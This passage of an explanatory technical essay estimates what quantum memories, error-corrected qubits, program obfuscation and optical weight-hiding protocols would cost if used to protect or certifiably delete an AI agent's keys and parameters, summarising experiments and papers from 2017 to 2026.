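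All three results in the table come from europium ions in a very cold crystal. Stray magnetic fields normally push the ions' nuclei out of step. Physicists reduce this effect by applying a 1.3 tesla field in a direction chosen so that small disturbances hardly change how fast the nuclei rotate. This keeps the nuclei in step for about 47 seconds. Radio pulses every tenth of a second then reverse the remaining drift, which extends the time to six hours.

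The radio pulses are also why single photons survive less well. Each pulse is slightly imperfect and disturbs some of the ions, which creates noise that can drown out a single photon. In 2022 an experiment without the strong magnetic field retrieved a signal 7.4 times as strong as the noise after 20 milliseconds, but only 2.5 times as strong after 100 milliseconds. A 2025 experiment with a different ion reached one second, but the signal was only 1.3 times as strong as the noise, too weak for storing qubits. The recent minute-scale result used a protocol that emits the retrieved light on a different transition from most of the noise.

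A higher concentration of europium makes the memory more efficient because the crystal absorbs more light, but the ions then disturb one another and lose coherence sooner.

Even in a perfect version of this memory at 2 kelvin, the nuclei would randomly change state after about 23 days on average. A signing key that has to last for years will therefore need error correction while it is stored.

### Error-corrected qubits

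*Quantum error correction* spreads one *logical* qubit over many physical ones. The machine repeatedly checks groups of physical qubits for consistency, which detects errors without revealing the stored information. If the physical qubits' error rates are low enough, adding more qubits makes the logical qubit more reliable.

*Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, that stored logical qubits in trapped barium ions and put them through 20 rounds of error checks.

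| Physical qubits used per logical qubit | Logical errors per round of checks |
|---|---|
| 13 | 5.5 in 10,000 |
| 37 | 3.8 in 100,000 |
| 73 | 5 in 1,000,000 |

Each step up in size reduced the error rate by a factor of about 12. The last figure is uncertain because it comes from only three failures in 29,000 runs. Part of the improvement came from lasers that returned ions to the qubit's two energy levels when they had slipped into others. At the middle size, the lasers reduced errors eightfold compared with a method that only swapped such ions out.

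*Scalable quantum error correction tailored for a heavy-hex qubit array* (2026) puts the error rate that a general-purpose quantum computer will need at between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹². Unclonable keys can need even lower rates because of the time they spend in storage. Suppose an agent's signing key has 256 logical qubits, each with an error rate of five per million rounds. One of them will typically fail after about 800 rounds. Lavasani and colleagues report decoding times that imply rounds of a few milliseconds. At 5 milliseconds per round, the key would last about four seconds.

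To keep the same key for a year with a 1% risk of failure, the error rate would have to fall to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ per round. If each step up in size kept cutting the error rate by a factor of 12, this would take nine more steps and about 940 physical qubits per logical qubit, or 240,000 for the key. Nobody knows whether the factor will hold in much larger machines.

Better codes might greatly reduce that number. *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026) reports that a team at the company QuEra has cut the ratio of physical to logical qubits for storage to about two to one. The review says going from today's tens of logical qubits to thousands still poses enormous challenges.

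A copy-protected program would need more storage than a signing key. Shmueli and Zhandry explain that existing designs, like one-time tokens, use a separate quantum state for each bit of the hashed input, so they need at least about λ² qubits, or 16,384 at λ = 128. Storing these for a year would take about 18 million physical qubits, by the same calculation as for the signing key.

Storage is also easier than computation. Lavasani and colleagues tested logical gates too, and at the middle size the error rate was about 7 in 100,000 for each randomly chosen operation on two logical qubits. They used only Clifford operations, which cannot compute the AND of two bits. Running a general program in superposition also needs gates that are harder to protect from errors, and a decoder that keeps up with the machine. The experiment decoded its results afterwards, although several of the decoders were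 fast enough to run live.

### The cost of obfuscation

Obfuscated programs are already too slow on ordinary computers, so better quantum hardware will not make obfuscation practical. In *5Gen-C* (2017), Brent Carmer, Alex Malozemoff and Mariana Raykova timed one design on a pseudorandom function with a 64-bit key and 12 bits of input, which takes about 62,000 logic gates. Obfuscating the function took just under four hours, and each run of the obfuscated version took around one hour.

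An ordinary processor can evaluate 62,000 gates in well under a millisecond, so obfuscation made the function more than a million times slower. The function was also tiny, since its 12-bit input can take only 4,096 values.

These figures are old, and the design behind them relied partly on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, so a quantum computer would break it. Cryptographers have since found constructions with better-understood foundations, but that does not in itself make programs faster, and protecting an agent would mean obfuscating a program vastly larger than 62,000 gates.

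### An agent with a trillion parameters

Suppose an agent is a neural network with a trillion parameters of 8 bits each. Encoding each bit in its own qubit would require 8 trillion qubits. The efficient certified-deletion scheme of Chung and colleagues would need slightly more, whereas earlier everlasting schemes would need roughly a quadrillion. Sending 8 trillion photons at the 1,000 per second that Hufnagel and colleagues achieved would take about 250 years. A source that produced a billion photons per second would finish in a little over two hours, but someone would still have to store them all.

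If an agent is only in storage, its maker can use far fewer qubits by encrypting the parameters with an ordinary cipher and using certified deletion only for the cipher's 256-bit key. In the earlier example of Broadbent and Islam's scheme, 40,000 qubits were enough for a message of about 7,500 bits, so the key would easily fit. The number of qubits would be the same for an agent of any size.

With this method, the holder may still have the encrypted parameters as ordinary data after he deletes the key, and he could read them if somebody ever broke the cipher. Encoding all the parameters in qubits would avoid this risk.

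An agent that has to run could also have a short quantum key. In a copy-protected program, the parameters sit inside the obfuscated code, which is ordinary data, and only the key that makes the code work is quantum. But the holder has to run the whole program in superposition, because measuring the key would use it up and a pirate could remove a step that only checked the key. The holder must then reverse the calculation to restore the key.

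To produce one *token* of text (a word or part of a word), a network that uses all its parameters performs about a trillion multiplications and additions. Each 8-bit multiplication and addition takes on the order of 100 *Toffoli gates*, the reversible form of AND. The calculation takes about 10¹⁴ gates, and reversing it doubles this to 2 × 10¹⁴. A quantum computer that performed a million such gates per second would need more than six years for one token. Many large networks use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which might reduce the time by a factor of ten or twenty.

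The quantum computer would also have to perform all those gates without an error. At the error rate that Lavasani and colleagues measured for two-qubit logical operations, the first error would typically come after about 14,000 operations. The agent needs about 14 billion times as many gates, and each one is harder to perform than the operations in the experiment.

None of this includes the overhead of obfuscation. If obfuscation slowed the agent by a factor of a million, less than the slowdown in the 2017 experiment, one token would take 2 × 10²⁰ gates. A better obfuscator could reduce that number enormously, so it is not a forecast. But even with no overhead from obfuscation, running the agent would be far beyond any existing quantum computer.

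The maker could instead protect only a small part of the agent. A component with a million parameters would take about 2 × 10⁸ gates per use before obfuscation. A machine with the error rates that researchers are aiming for, 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹², could run that many gates. But the rest of the agent would be ordinary data, and someone who kept it might be able to train a replacement for the missing component.

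One-time tokens avoid quantum computation on this scale, but they still need the obfuscator and don't limit an agent whose answers are predictable.

### Neural-network weights sent in laser light

*Quantum-secure multiparty deep learning* (Sulimany, Vadlamani and colleagues, 2024), from a group at MIT, proposes a way to use quantum physics with neural networks that needs neither a quantum computer nor obfuscation. In its setup, a server owns a network and a client has private data, such as a hospital with a patient's scan. The client wants the network's answer without revealing the scan, and the server doesn't want to reveal the network's *weights*, the numbers learned in training.

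1. The server writes the weights of one layer into the strength and phase of very weak laser pulses and sends them to the client.
2. The client passes the pulses through optical components set according to its data. The light interferes so that one output pulse carries the weighted sum that the network needs.
3. The client amplifies that pulse, measures part of it and puts the rest back with the other pulses.
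4. The client reverses the optical operation and returns the light to the server.
5. The server measures how noisy the returned light is. A client that measured more than it should have will have added extra noise, and the server uses the amount of noise to calculate an upper limit on what the client could have learned.

The method works because quantum noise largely hides a weight carried by only a few photons. The client needs only the sum of hundreds of weighted terms, which stands out clearly. To learn the individual weights, the client would have to measure the pulses separately, which would disturb them.

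Sulimany and colleagues simulated the protocol but did not build it. They trained an ordinary network that recognised handwritten digits with 98% accuracy, then added the quantum noise in software. With an average of four photons per weight, accuracy stayed above 96%. The client could learn less than 0.1 bits about each weight per query, and the server less than 0.01 bits about each element of the client's data.

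A network of this size, with about 620,000 weights, leaks at most roughly 8 kilobytes per query. Leakage per weight falls as layers get wider, because the noise from the client's measurement spreads over more pulses. To stop a client from combining what it learns from many queries, for each query the server can send different weights that compute the same function.

The guarantee becomes much weaker over longer distances. With the fibre losses typical of a city network, the limit on what a client can learn rises to as much as 4 bits per weight. Sulimany and colleagues note that heavily compressed networks can work with as little as 1 bit per weight, so a client might learn enough to build a usable copy. The analysis also covers only clients that attack each pulse separately. A client with a quantum computer might do better by measuring many pulses jointly.

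Building the system would also be difficult. The proposed optical circuits can currently handle only a few dozen pulses at once, but the digit network has 784 inputs. Sulimany and Trajtenberg-Mills (2026), in *Quantum-Secured AI*, list a laboratory prototype among the next steps. They also say the noise check mainly detects cheating after it happens, and they would like a method that prevents it.

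Even a perfect version would not prove that anyone had deleted an agent. The server keeps the weights as ordinary data and has to send them again for every query. The returned light limits what the client could have learned, so it could help a company show that its customers had not copied the weights. In Dai's merger, the other agent worries about the party in the server's position, which can copy the file at any time without disturbing the light.
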